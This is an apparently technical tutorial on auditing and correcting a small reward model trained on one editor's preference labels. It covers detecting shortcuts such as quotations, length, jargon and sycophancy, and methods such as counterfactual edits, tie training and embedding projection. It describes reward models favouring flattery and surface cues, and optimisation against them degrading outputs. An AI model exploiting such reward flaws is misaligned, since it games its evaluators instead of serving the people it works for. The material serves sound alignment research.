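| Criterion | AUC after scrambling | Surface variance explained | AUC over all jokes | AUC within strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mark, disguised | 0.51 | 89% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
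| Planted mark, literal | 0.51 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Real: the reveal is present and easy to locate | 0.49 | 5% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Real: the point survives as a quotable line | 0.49 | 3% | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Scrambling missed the planted mark because it moved the mark away from the end of the joke. The other two measurements detected it, but the regression had the mark as an input and the strata were jokes with and without it, so these methods can only confirm a cue that someone already suspects. A fourth test found the mark without this information, using a classifier trained on short sequences of characters. The classifier's scores had correlations of about 0.6 with the planted criteria, compared with 0.22 or less for the two real criteria.

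That classifier can miss rare cues. In a set of 141,644 titles of proposed code changes, an automatic notice appeared in only 85 and was not among the classifier's most important character sequences. Changes with the notice had a recorded acceptance rate of 19%, compared with 86% for the rest. The researchers found this cue with a separate test for standard phrases.

The statistical tests did much worse on 68 criteria that the researchers had already listed as nuisances, flagging only six. For the other 62, the researchers relied on a language model to judge whether each criterion described the work itself or how it was collected. Spangher and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that no statistic can determine whether length is part of what readers value, because that depends on what the developer wants to measure.

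The audit raised no false alarms on 112 criteria that the researchers considered real, but they had already screened these criteria with some of the same tests, which makes the result weaker evidence of the audit's accuracy. They also warn that scrambling can wrongly flag a sound criterion that does not depend on word order, such as whether a legal comment cites specific statutes.

The editor's developer can scramble the words in the labelled summaries, compute new embeddings, and see how many pairs the head still ranks correctly. If accuracy falls only from 75% to 70%, most of the head's success does not depend on word order. The stratified check is harder with so few labels. If only 40 of the 300 pairs match closely in length, the head's accuracy on them has a margin of error of about 15 points.

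### How many finds are false

Every automatic search tests many candidates, and some will pass by chance. Suppose a language model proposes 400 properties, each of which favours one of the two summaries in every pair. In the long run, twenty of them agree with the editor's choices 60% of the time. The other 380 are irrelevant and agree 50% of the time.

With 300 labels, a property passes the usual 5% significance test if its agreement is at least 5.7 points from 50%. About 19 of the 20 real predictors will pass, but so will 5% of the irrelevant properties, which adds another 19. About half of the properties that pass are therefore false positives, and the individual test results don't show which ones.

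The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false find to at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which UNMASK uses, is less strict and limits the expected share of finds that are false. The table gives approximate expected results, assuming the candidates are independent. In its last row, candidates must pass in 210 pairs and then again in the other 90, as in UNMASK's 70/30 split.

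| Rule | Agreement needed | Real predictors found, out of 20 | Irrelevant properties found, out of 380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test, no correction | 55.7% | 19 | 19 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 59.1% | 13 | 0.6 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 61.1% | 7 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg on 210 pairs, then a 5% test on 90 | 61.5%, then 60.3% | 3 | 0.01 |

The strictest procedure, Bonferroni, produces almost no false positives but misses 17 of the 20 real predictors. Ravuru and Srivastava could use it on their main tasks because they searched 5,000 examples. With that many pairs, Bonferroni would require only 52.7% agreement, and all 20 predictors would pass easily.

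The Bonferroni correction makes rare properties the hardest to detect. If only 13 pairs have a phrase in one summary but not the other, and the summary with the phrase wins all 13, the two-sided probability of that result by chance is 1 in 4,096. The Bonferroni threshold is 1 in 8,000, so the phrase cannot pass, however harmful it may be.

The developer can recover some statistical power by reusing the shuffled labels from the first check. The developer records the highest agreement among all 400 candidates in each shuffle, then sets the threshold at the level that only 5% of shuffles exceed. This gives the same protection as Bonferroni but accounts for overlap between candidates. For example, word count, sentence count and character count are nearly the same property, so the correction should not treat them as three separate chances of a false find.

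How strict the test should be depends on how the results will be used. A developer who wants to publish the claim that the editor favours quotations should correct for multiple comparisons. If the goal is a list of possible shortcuts to test directly, it is better to accept some false positives, even half of a list of 38, because each candidate takes little effort to test and missing a real shortcut may spoil the generator's outputs.

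The developer can also search the fitted reward instead of the labels. The generator can produce 10,000 new pairs of summaries, and the reward head can rank each pair without the editor. With so many pairs, a property needs only 51.9% agreement to pass the Bonferroni test for 400 candidates, so chance finds are no longer a serious problem. The search then lists properties that correlate with a high score, including any that the head learned from chance patterns in the original 300 labels. The list doesn't prove that a property such as quotations raises the score itself, because accurate summaries may also contain more quotations.

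## Testing a suspected cue by changing it alone

The search in the previous section might show that the highest-scoring summaries contain many direct quotations. To find out whether the quotations themselves raise the score, the developer changes only the quotations and scores the summary again.

### How the test works

For quotations, the test has four steps:

1. Take a few hundred of the generator's summaries, all of articles outside the training set.
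2. In each one, replace a direct quotation with a paraphrase of the same length and content. The two versions form a counterfactual pair.
3. Score both versions.
4. Compare the scores across all the pairs.

Three figures are worth reporting. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the version with the quotation scores higher, so 50% means no preference. The mean score change is the average of r(with quotation) − r(without), divided by the standard deviation of scores among summaries of the same article. The flip rate is how often the edit changes which summary scores higher when each summary is compared with a rival summary of the same article.

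A head that adds 0.01 standard deviations to the score for every quotation has a win rate of 100% but a flip rate close to zero. If scores follow a bell curve, a constant bonus of 0.3 standard deviations flips about 8% of comparisons with a rival, and a bonus of one standard deviation flips about 26%.

### Two questions with very different costs

The number of pairs depends on how small a preference the developer wants to detect. The usual formula, given in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, is

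N ≥ [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

Here p₀ is the win rate if there is no preference (0.5) and p₁ is the win rate the test should be able to detect. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real preference (80% power).

| Win rate to detect | Pairs needed | Editor's time at two minutes a pair |
|---|---|---|
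| 75% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 70% | 47 | 1.6 hours |
| 60% | 194 | 6.5 hours |
| 55% | 783 | 26 hours |

Testing whether the reward model responds to quotations is cheap, because it takes only rewrites and scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, paid about $60 to have a language model rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. At that price, a developer can test every suspected cue on the list with thousands of pairs.

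Finding out whether the editor responds to quotations takes many judgments. Detecting a 60:40 preference takes 194, nearly two thirds as many as the original 300. With 40 pairs, the editor's preference would have to be about 72:28 for the same chance of detection. If the editor splits 20 to 20, the 95% interval for the win rate still runs from 35% to 65%, which is far from proving indifference. Allowing ties helps, since forty ties are much better evidence of indifference than twenty wins each way.

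The editor should judge these pairs without knowing which version is which, so that their choices show whether quotations sway them. Afterwards, the developer can point out the difference and ask whether quotations *should* count.

If the head responds to quotations and the editor doesn't, the head has learned a shortcut. If only the editor responds, and stands by that response, the head is missing a causal feature. If both respond, the developer still has to compare how strongly each responds.

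### Five properties tested on models and people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares the preferences of people and reward models on the same edited pairs of answers. It tests length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each property, a language model produced 100 pairs in which one version exaggerated the property. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid online annotators for four of the properties and three of the researchers for vagueness, which often required specialist knowledge to judge. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, scored the same answers.

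Overall, the reward models preferred the inflated version in over 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. The results for single properties are more informative. The models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked structure about as much, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. A developer who looked only at the models' win rates would have flagged structure as a spurious cue and missed jargon. The models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people did in 33.7%.

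Similar win rates can also hide disagreement on individual pairs. The models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of pairs.

The researchers then measured how much each property differed within a pair and correlated this difference with the choices. The average correlation was slightly negative for the human labels (−0.12) but clearly positive for a strong reward model's choices (+0.36). The training data may partly explain this gap. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, labellers preferred it 54.4% of the time. However, different people labelled the training data and judged the edited pairs, so some of the gap may be a difference in taste between the two groups.

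The human votes were also noisy. The study's agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people voting at random would average 75%. The annotators averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so the majority in any one of those pairs was often little better than chance. Some of the 39.4% disagreement must come from this noise. Win rates over 100 pairs are more reliable, with a margin of error of about nine points for length.

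Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five newer, high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Scores also depended on the order of answers and on styles typical of particular language models.

### When an edit changes more than one property

The main objection to these tests is that nobody can change just one property of a text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* illustrates its length test with two answers to a question about the benefits of exercise. The short answer names three benefits, and the long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A reward model that prefers the long answer may be rewarding the extra information rather than the length.

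Some side effects occur whatever the language model is asked to change. Reber and colleagues noticed that theirs nearly always corrected typos. Their remedy is to have the model rewrite the text twice, first changing the property and then changing it back. The developer compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Both rewrites have clean spelling because the model produced both.

Researchers compared estimates from one rewrite and two rewrites on a property that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, after adding typos to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. The rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, and so did the second rewrite, which restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct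 answer of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on its direction, and that they add to the score separately from the property under test. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a rewriter tends to add detail when it lengthens a text and cut detail when it shortens one. In the five-property study, the sample pair for length still differs in content even though the study used double rewriting.

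A model may also react to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a language model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, so the first result may not reflect gender bias. They recommend comparing the targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. When they applied this control to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. They still detected gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from biographies.

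Yang and colleagues studied language models that answer questions, but a reward head could have the same problem. Random sensitivity to wording inflates the flip rate. It affects the win rate and the mean score change much less, because it raises scores about as often as it lowers them. The developer still needs the paraphrase control in case rewording raises scores systematically, as the typo corrections did.

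*RewardExplainer* tests each proposed reason for a score in both directions. An editing model adds the property to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. It edits the words that carry the property. To make an answer more assertive, for example, it may only change "can expect" to "should expect". For one reward model, 46% of the reasons that GPT-4o proposed passed when the property was added, but only 36% passed both ways, so a plausible explanation of a score is evidently weak evidence until it is tested. An explainer trained on the results of such tests reached 48%.

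This two-way design can make a cue seem to affect scores even when it doesn't. Almost any rewrite may raise the score of a low-scoring answer or lower the score of a high-scoring one, because rewriting removes some of what made the score extreme. Applying both edits to randomly chosen answers avoids the problem.

The developer can also check the edits by reading fifty pairs and discarding any in which the facts changed, which takes none of the editor's time. Automatic checks are weaker. For example, a check for minimum word overlap will usually pass an edit that inserts "not" and reverses the meaning.

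The best protection is probably to use several edits with different side effects. For quotations, the developer could paraphrase the quoted words, delete only the quotation marks, or add a quotation to a summary that had none. If all three edits shift the score in the expected direction, quotations are the most likely explanation because they are what the edits have in common. If only the punctuation matters, the head has learned a narrower cue than quotations in general.

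### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on a cue

Edits can also guide training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the preferred answer in each training pair to check how much the reward model's preference depends on surface features. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, remove formatting, repeated sentences and confident stock phrases. For mathematics and code, the edits must keep every number.

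Let m be the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, and m_k its lead after edit k. The pair's sensitivity score is

s = average of |m − m_k| + μ × (share of edits that make m_k negative),

where μ sets the extra penalty for a reversed preference. The pair's loss is then multiplied by the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If the only edit cuts the lead from 1.0 to 0.7, the pair gets a weight of 0.7. If it cuts the lead from 0.8 to −0.1, the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1. The edited answers are not added to the training data. When Liu and colleagues also trained on them, results were slightly worse.

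They trained reward models of two sizes and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The hard part of RM-Bench contains pairs in which surface cues are a poor guide to the better answer.

| Model and test | Ordinary training | DynaCF |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, RM-Bench | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| 4 billion parameters, RM-Bench hard part | 41.3% | 50.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% |
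| 8 billion parameters, RM-Bench | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| 8 billion parameters, RM-Bench hard part | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 8 billion parameters, RewardBench 2 | 67.9% | 68.0% |

The largest gain is on the hard part, but guessing would score 50% there, and the smaller model, which had been misled into scoring below that, still did no better than chance. The method added about 12% overhead to training. Sensitivity depends on what the model has learned so far, so it mattered a good deal when the sensitivity scores were computed. When they were computed only once, before training, the smaller model reached just 66.4% on RM-Bench, lower than with ordinary training.

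Nobody has tested DynaCF on a few hundred labels, but a rough calculation shows what it might do to the editor's pairs. If the 285 pairs that agree with the quotation cue fell to a weight of 0.1 and the 15 counterexamples kept their full weight, the counterexamples would carry 34% of the total weight instead of 5%. These weights are plausible because the extra quotations in the counterexamples are in the rejected summary, which the method doesn't edit. But the weighting would also reduce precision. By the usual formula for weighted data, (Σw)²/Σw², the 300 pairs would be equivalent to only about 106 equally weighted ones, so chance correlations would become stronger.

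The developer would also have to set the scale carefully, because the sensitivity score s is in raw reward units and doubles if every reward score doubles. A heavily penalised head produces only small leads, so it would leave the weights almost unchanged.

### A trial of selection before deployment

Edits test only the properties someone has thought of. The developer can look for others by running the selection procedure and reading what it picks.

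For the editor's project, the generator could write 256 summaries of each of 40 new articles, and the reward head could score them all. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that one such pool is enough to work out the result of best-of-N for every N up to the pool's size. Rank the K summaries of an article from the lowest score (1) to the highest (K). If the developer draws N of them at random, the summary ranked j wins with probability

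(j−1 choose N−1) / (K choose N).

The average of any property, weighted by these probabilities, is its expected level in the winner. The developer can therefore plot length, quotations, confident phrases and any other suspected cue against N without new labels. These plots can reveal even small bonuses. For example, if half the candidates have a cue that adds half a standard deviation to their scores, the cue appears in about 71% of winners at N = 16 and 81% at N = 256.

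A rising curve does not prove that the reward favours the property. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), several reward models preferred the version without a keyword in matched pairs, yet gave higher average scores to answers with the keyword during best-of-N, because those answers were better. The developer needs both the edit test and the plot because they measure different things. The developer can also use the plot to see when a property leaves the range found in the labelled summaries, where the head's training data contains no evidence about the property's value.

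The editor then judges a few dozen of the top-scored summaries. For each of the 40 articles, the editor might compare the winner among all 256 with the winner among a random eight, shown in random order and without their scores. Comparing the winner with a random summary would be too easy a test. In the earlier quotation example, the winner among 10,000 candidates is worse than the winner among 100 but still better on average than a random summary.

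Forty judgments can detect only a large loss of quality. In that same example, an editor would prefer the winner among 100 to the winner among 10,000 only about 55% of the time, and establishing that preference takes nearly 800 pairs. The editor can learn more by reading the winners than by counting wins. If a fault appears in 10% of them, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 40 will have it, and the editor may well name a cue that nobody had listed. The trial can also expose a property that is good in moderation but harmful in excess. Adding one quotation to an ordinary summary may do no harm, but selection can produce a summary that is almost entirely quotations.

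Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 candidate answers per request. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. One reward model did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by N = 32. Another got worse from the start and lost 16.5 points. The other 59 combinations passed this check, which is fairly reassuring. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as a measure based only on the top scores. But these tasks had automatic correctness checks, so the researchers could label every candidate, which an editor cannot do.

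Passing a best-of-N test at a small N is weak evidence that a reward model will pass at a larger one. At N = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of the generator's outputs by score. If the reward goes wrong only in the top 0.1%, the winner comes from that region 1.6% of the time at N = 16, 6% at N = 64 and 63% at N = 1,000. *RewardBench 2* used 16 candidates in its best-of-N tests. Gui and colleagues prove that even excellent results on a pool of candidates cannot rule out a decline when N is larger than the pool.

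Reinforcement learning optimises against the reward model more strongly than best-of-N selection, which Stiennon and colleagues described as only a mild form of optimisation. A developer who moves from selection to reinforcement learning therefore needs to run a new trial on the trained generator's outputs, with fresh judgments from the editor, and should repeat it at several points during training.

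## Using a few more labels to remove a shortcut

Suppose the edit test shows that the reward head gives higher scores for quotations, which the editor has said shouldn't count. The editor can spare another 100 minutes, enough for 50 judgments. Judging 50 more pairs from the same source would do very little to remove this shortcut. Other uses of the time would do much more, and some corrections need no new preference labels.

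### What 50 more pairs can change

Fifty random pairs would contain two or three counterexamples on average, with an 8% chance of none. Adding the fifty pairs would also slightly weaken the chance correlations between irrelevant cues and the labels, lowering the strongest from 0.24 to about 0.22.

A simplified calculation shows how the options compare. Let a quality feature favour the winner in every pair and quotations favour it in 95% of pairs, with both taking the values +1 and −1. Using the earlier approximation for small leads, the weights a on quality and b on quotations solve

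(n + Λ)a + Cb = 2n

Ca + (n + T + Λ)b = 2C.

Here n is the number of ordinary pairs, C is the number that agree with the cue minus the number of counterexamples, and Λ is the total penalty, set at 300. T is the sum of the squared differences in the cue across ties, which are pairs of equal value that differ in the cue.

| Added to the editor's 300 pairs | Weight on quotations divided by weight on quality |
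|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 |
| 50 random pairs | 0.74 |
| 50 chosen pairs, half of them counterexamples | 0.52 |
| 50 counterexamples | 0.37 |
| 50 ties with the usual difference in quotations | 0.66 |
| 50 ties with three times the usual difference | 0.33 |
| 1,000 ties with the usual difference | 0.20 |

Counterexamples are far more useful than random pairs, but the developer has to find them before the editor has judged them. One way is to generate thousands of pairs and score each pair twice, with and without the contribution of quotations. If the two scorings rank the summaries differently, the pair is a good candidate. Only the editor can say which summary is better, and in some of these pairs the editor will prefer the one the cue favours.

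Active learning uses the model's own predictions to choose which pairs the evaluator judges next, and it may find counterexamples even when nobody has identified the cue. A common rule is to pick the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%. In the simplified example, the original head gives the winner a 79% chance when quotations agree with quality and 55% when they don't, so this rule would pick the counterexamples. The rule fails when the shortcut is much stronger than the quality feature, because the head then predicts the wrong winner for the counterexamples with high confidence. Choosing pairs on which resampled heads make different predictions has a similar weakness, since all the heads may share the shortcut.

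The developer can also make counterexamples by inserting a factual error into a summary and adding quotations to it, so the correct label is known in advance. However, such pairs teach the head only about the kinds of error the developer thought to insert.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data and labelling them at random. If the head gives one side of a tie a lead of m, the average loss over the two possible labels is

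−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)] ≈ 0.69 + m²/8.

The loss on a tied pair is smallest when the score gap m is zero, so each tie penalises the gap that the cue produces. The quality features are the same in both responses and cancel, so a tie does not directly affect their weights. An ordinary weight penalty, by contrast, shrinks every weight, including those on the quality features.

In a simple case, Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce the cue's weight to at most this fraction of its former size:

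αλ / [αλ + (1 − α)σ²].

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, λ is the average squared difference in the cue in those pairs, and σ² is the same average in the ties. With 300 ordinary pairs and 50 ties, the fraction is 86% if the cue differs by the same amount in both, and 40% if it differs three times as much in the ties. The size of the contrast therefore matters as much as the number of ties. But the contrast has a limit, because a summary made almost entirely of quotations is no longer as good as the original.

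With only 50 ties, random labels can themselves create a small preference. About one time in five, at least 30 of the 50 labels will favour the same side of the cue. The developer can prevent this by entering every tie twice, once with each label, and giving each copy half weight.

Because the labels are random, the editor doesn't have to supply them and only needs to confirm, on a small sample, that the edits leave the value unchanged. The developer can then use a language model to produce a thousand more ties.

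Moya and colleagues tested the method on invented hotel descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and some amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but correlated closely with it in the training data. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality, one with the most attractive values for all seven details and the other with the least attractive. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with added ties that made up 30% of the combined training set.

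| Link between the seven details and quality in the test | Ordinary training | Training with ties |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92% | 92% |
| Removed | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% |

A small remaining reliance on the details could explain why the model trained with ties did better with the link reversed than with it removed. If the details run exactly opposite to quality, a weak shortcut narrows the better response's lead in every pair but never overturns it, whereas random details sometimes outweigh a small difference in quality. The 83% is therefore the better guide to how much of the shortcut remained.

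Adding ties gave diminishing returns. When ties made up 10% of the training set, about 560 in all, accuracy with the link reversed rose by 11 points. Raising their share to 50% brought the total gain to 22 points.

The main doubt about the editor's project is whether its dataset is large enough. In Moya and colleagues' neural-network run, ties made little visible difference on the smallest datasets, which had at least 2,000 pairs. The same threshold may not apply to the editor's reward head, because it only weights existing features, while the network had to form its own. Still, results from 5,000 hotel pairs don't show that ties will work with 300.

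### Choosing the ties with the largest score gap

Some ties correct a reward model more than others. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores both sides equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and keep those whose two sides differ most in score. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

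For a linear model, the paper shows that a tie's effect is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the two scores, times the difference in spurious features. A larger gap means a stronger effect and also suggests that the tie varies the features the model relies on most, though the latter assumes that the feature differences are normally distributed with the same covariance as in the ordinary data. Choosing ties by their gap requires only the scores, and in most of the experiments it worked about as well as calculating each tie's effect, which takes much more compute.

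The test closest to the editor's project used a linear model with 20 features and 1,000 comparisons. When the cues carried no information about quality, accuracy was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 ties picked at random and 80.2% with the 100 largest gaps. The researchers also fine-tuned language models on 5,000 comparisons in two tasks: a new version of the hotel task and one where safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones.

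| Task and test | 500 ties picked at random | 500 ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, link removed | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Hotels, link reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis, link removed | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Emojis, link reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% |

With 100 selected ties, accuracy was only 56% on hotels and 50% on emojis when the link was reversed. On the emoji task, adding all 2,000 candidate ties lowered accuracy in training conditions from 96.1% to 92.6%.

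The method assumes that the developer already knows the cue and can change it without changing the value. This was easy in these experiments, since removing an emoji leaves the rest of the text intact. Rewriting a quotation is riskier because the rewrite may accidentally remove an important fact. The reward head may then rightly give that pair a large gap, and the selection rule will select the failed edit over true ties. The editor should therefore check the ties with the largest gaps first.

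When nobody knows the cue, Moya and colleagues point to an existing method that takes two responses written for other requests and treats them as a tie for the current one. In the editor's project, this would mean pairing two summaries of unrelated articles. Neither summarizes the current article, so any gap between their scores must come from something that doesn't depend on the article. Such ties need no human labels, but they would also discourage the head from rewarding clear writing. The theory doesn't cover these ties, because the two texts differ in more than spurious features.

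### Asking which features mattered

A preference label records which option a person chose but not why. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also ask people which features mattered. They assume any feature a person doesn't mention was irrelevant to that choice. They then swap the irrelevant features between the two options, keep the label, and add the result as a new pair.

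Suppose a person prefers mushroom A to mushroom B because of its colour, and A is also heavier. The new pair gives A's weight to B and B's to A, and A is still preferred. If k features are irrelevant, one answer yields 2^k − 1 new pairs. In the editor's data, the method would create a counterexample from each of the 285 pairs that agree with the quotation cue. Adding swapped copies of all 300 pairs would completely remove the link between quotations and the labels, so the weight on quotations in the simplified calculation would be zero.

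Peng and colleagues tested this with 36 people, each of whom answered 30 questions about mushrooms with six features. Models that also learned from the descriptions needed fewer comparisons to reach the same accuracy, especially when few features affected the reward. People who gave descriptions didn't take significantly longer than people who only compared mushrooms, although with 12 people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants followed scoring rules that the researchers had given them, which is easier than explaining one's own taste in summaries.

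The researchers acknowledge that swapping features may be difficult in text. Moving a quotation from one summary to another can change its length, accuracy and meaning. Treating silence as indifference is also risky, because an editor who rejects a summary for a wrong date may care about its tone without mentioning it. Asking directly about a suspected cue avoids that guess.

### Removing a direction from the embedding

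A developer can also correct the reward model without new preference labels. Fein and colleagues collect texts with and without a property, average the embeddings of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, this difference of means is a direction p in the embedding. They then remove it from each new embedding h by projection:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

The strength α is 1 for complete removal. With a linear head, the correction is the same as replacing the weights w with w − α(w·p)p, so a developer can make it without retraining.

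Fein and colleagues applied the method to five reward models, four of them recent. To test for length bias, they took school mathematics problems and compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a wordy one averaging 477. An unbiased model should choose the correct answer equally often whether it is concise or wordy. The oldest model chose it more often when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this correction went too far. The models also differ in other ways, so the cause is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to repeat the edit test after any correction.

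Projection reduced the length bias in both directions. It also reduced a bias against expressions of uncertainty. Before projection, that bias had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". A bias towards answers in particular positions fell significantly in three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three corrections applied.

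The length correction also worked when the models chose among 64 candidate answers. Fein and colleagues built the direction from 293 prompts and tested it on 512 others. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. A few hundred prompts may be enough to find a useful direction, at least for length.

Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy with questions that each model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement higher in 24% to 63% of cases. Projection couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm. The researchers also class sensitivity to the styles of particular language models as resistant to projection, because style is closely tied to content.

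### When the cue overlaps with quality

The sycophancy result illustrates a general objection to removing cues. If a cue and a causal feature share part of the embedding, removing the cue also removes some of the feature. Suppose the head scores along the quality direction, and the cue's direction has a cosine of 0.7 with it. Fully projecting out the cue's direction then removes 49% of the head's response to quality.

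Fein and colleagues found such a loss when they tested whether models preferred confident wording on questions the models could answer. Removing the confidence directions completely cut the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.35 to 0.13 in one model and from 0.27 to 0.10 in another. At half strength, the correlation stayed at 0.35 in the first and rose to 0.33 in the second. A third model did best with complete removal, so the best strength varies by model, and choosing it requires examples with known answers.

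The developer can avoid most of the overlap by finding the direction from edited pairs that differ only in quotations. A direction found by comparing ordinary summaries with many and few quotations will also contain whatever else distinguishes them, including quality. Ties constrain the head less than projection does because the ordinary pairs still influence the fit, so the head can keep using a shared direction if the editor's choices strongly support it.

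Losing some accuracy may still be worthwhile, especially for a developer who selects among hundreds of candidates. In the earlier noisy-reading example, dropping the cue lowered accuracy by five points on familiar pairs but raised it by eight once the correlation had disappeared. Neither ties nor projection can add information about quality that the embedding lacks.

### Unlabelled and synthetic data

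The generator can produce unlimited summaries that nobody has judged. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) use such unlabelled texts to adapt a reward model to new conditions. They train a second head, the critic, to distinguish the embeddings of labelled texts from those of unlabelled ones. At the same time, they adjust the language model so that the critic fails but the reward head still predicts the labels.

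On a safety dataset with 10 labelled examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones, this raised average accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. The same model reached 100% when trained on labels for the full dataset, so the task was much easier than predicting one editor's taste. In a separate test, a reward model had to find the odd one out among five foods. If four were always fruits in training, the model could learn to pick whatever wasn't a fruit. Models trained only on the labelled data often did no better than chance on other foods, while the adapted models did much better without any labels for those foods.

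Wu and Choudhury warn that the method can itself learn a shortcut. It might give fruits and vegetables similar embeddings while the reward head still learns "not fruit". If quotations and quality are also correlated in the unlabelled summaries, those summaries can't show that quotations are irrelevant. The method also requires training the language model against the critic, which can be unstable and loses the safety of a frozen embedding.

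Tao and colleagues instead create new pairs directly in embedding space. They train a small network called a variational autoencoder to compress each embedding into a few numbers and reconstruct it. Slightly changing those numbers yields new embeddings, which keep the "preferred" or "rejected" labels of the originals. When this quadrupled a set of 100 pairs, the average score of the best of 16 answers, as judged by a separate reward model, rose from 0.68 to 0.93. Creating the pairs and training on them took 0.4 hours, compared with 5.2 hours for a method that generated new text.

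This is encouraging for small datasets, but the method probably won't remove a systematic shortcut. If preferred summaries usually contain more quotations, their synthetic neighbours will too. The autoencoder's training also pushes preferred and rejected embeddings apart, which could strengthen any cue that separates them. The main experiments measured the quality of selected answers but didn't test what happens when a cue stops predicting quality.

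### An example allocation of 50 labels

The following split is an illustration for the editor's project, not a tested recipe. It assumes that quotations are the only confirmed shortcut.

| Judgments | What the editor compares | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Versions of one summary that differ only in quotations, chosen for their large score gaps | Check that the edits produce real ties |
| 25 | New pairs in which the scores with and without quotations favour different summaries | Find counterexamples and learn what matters in them |
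| 15 | Summaries selected by the old and corrected heads, where the two choices differ | Test whether the correction helps |

The editor should judge the 10 tie checks first. If the editor prefers one version in several of them, either the edits have damaged the summaries or the editor does care about quotations, and the developer should ask which before going further. Even if all 10 are ties, up to 26% of similar edits could still be faulty (at 95% confidence), so the developer should read a larger sample for changed facts. The developer can then create 1,000 ties and enter each one twice, once with each label.

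For the 25 new pairs, the editor also gives a brief reason for each choice. If 15 of the pairs are counterexamples, the number of counterexamples doubles to 30. In the simplified calculation, these pairs and the 1,000 ties together reduce the relative weight on quotations from 0.76 to 0.17. The ties alone would reduce it to 0.20. The new pairs are still useful because, unlike the ties, they show what the editor values when quotations would predict the wrong choice.

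After refitting, the developer repeats the edit test to check that the head hasn't started to penalise quotations. The editor then compares the 15 pairs of selected summaries without knowing which head selected which. The corrected head would need to win at least 12 comparisons for the result to be unlikely by chance. If its true win rate is 80%, it has about a 65% chance of winning that many. If the head no longer responds to quotations but its selections are no better, the embedding may not represent what the editor values, and the developer should try a different one before asking for more labels.
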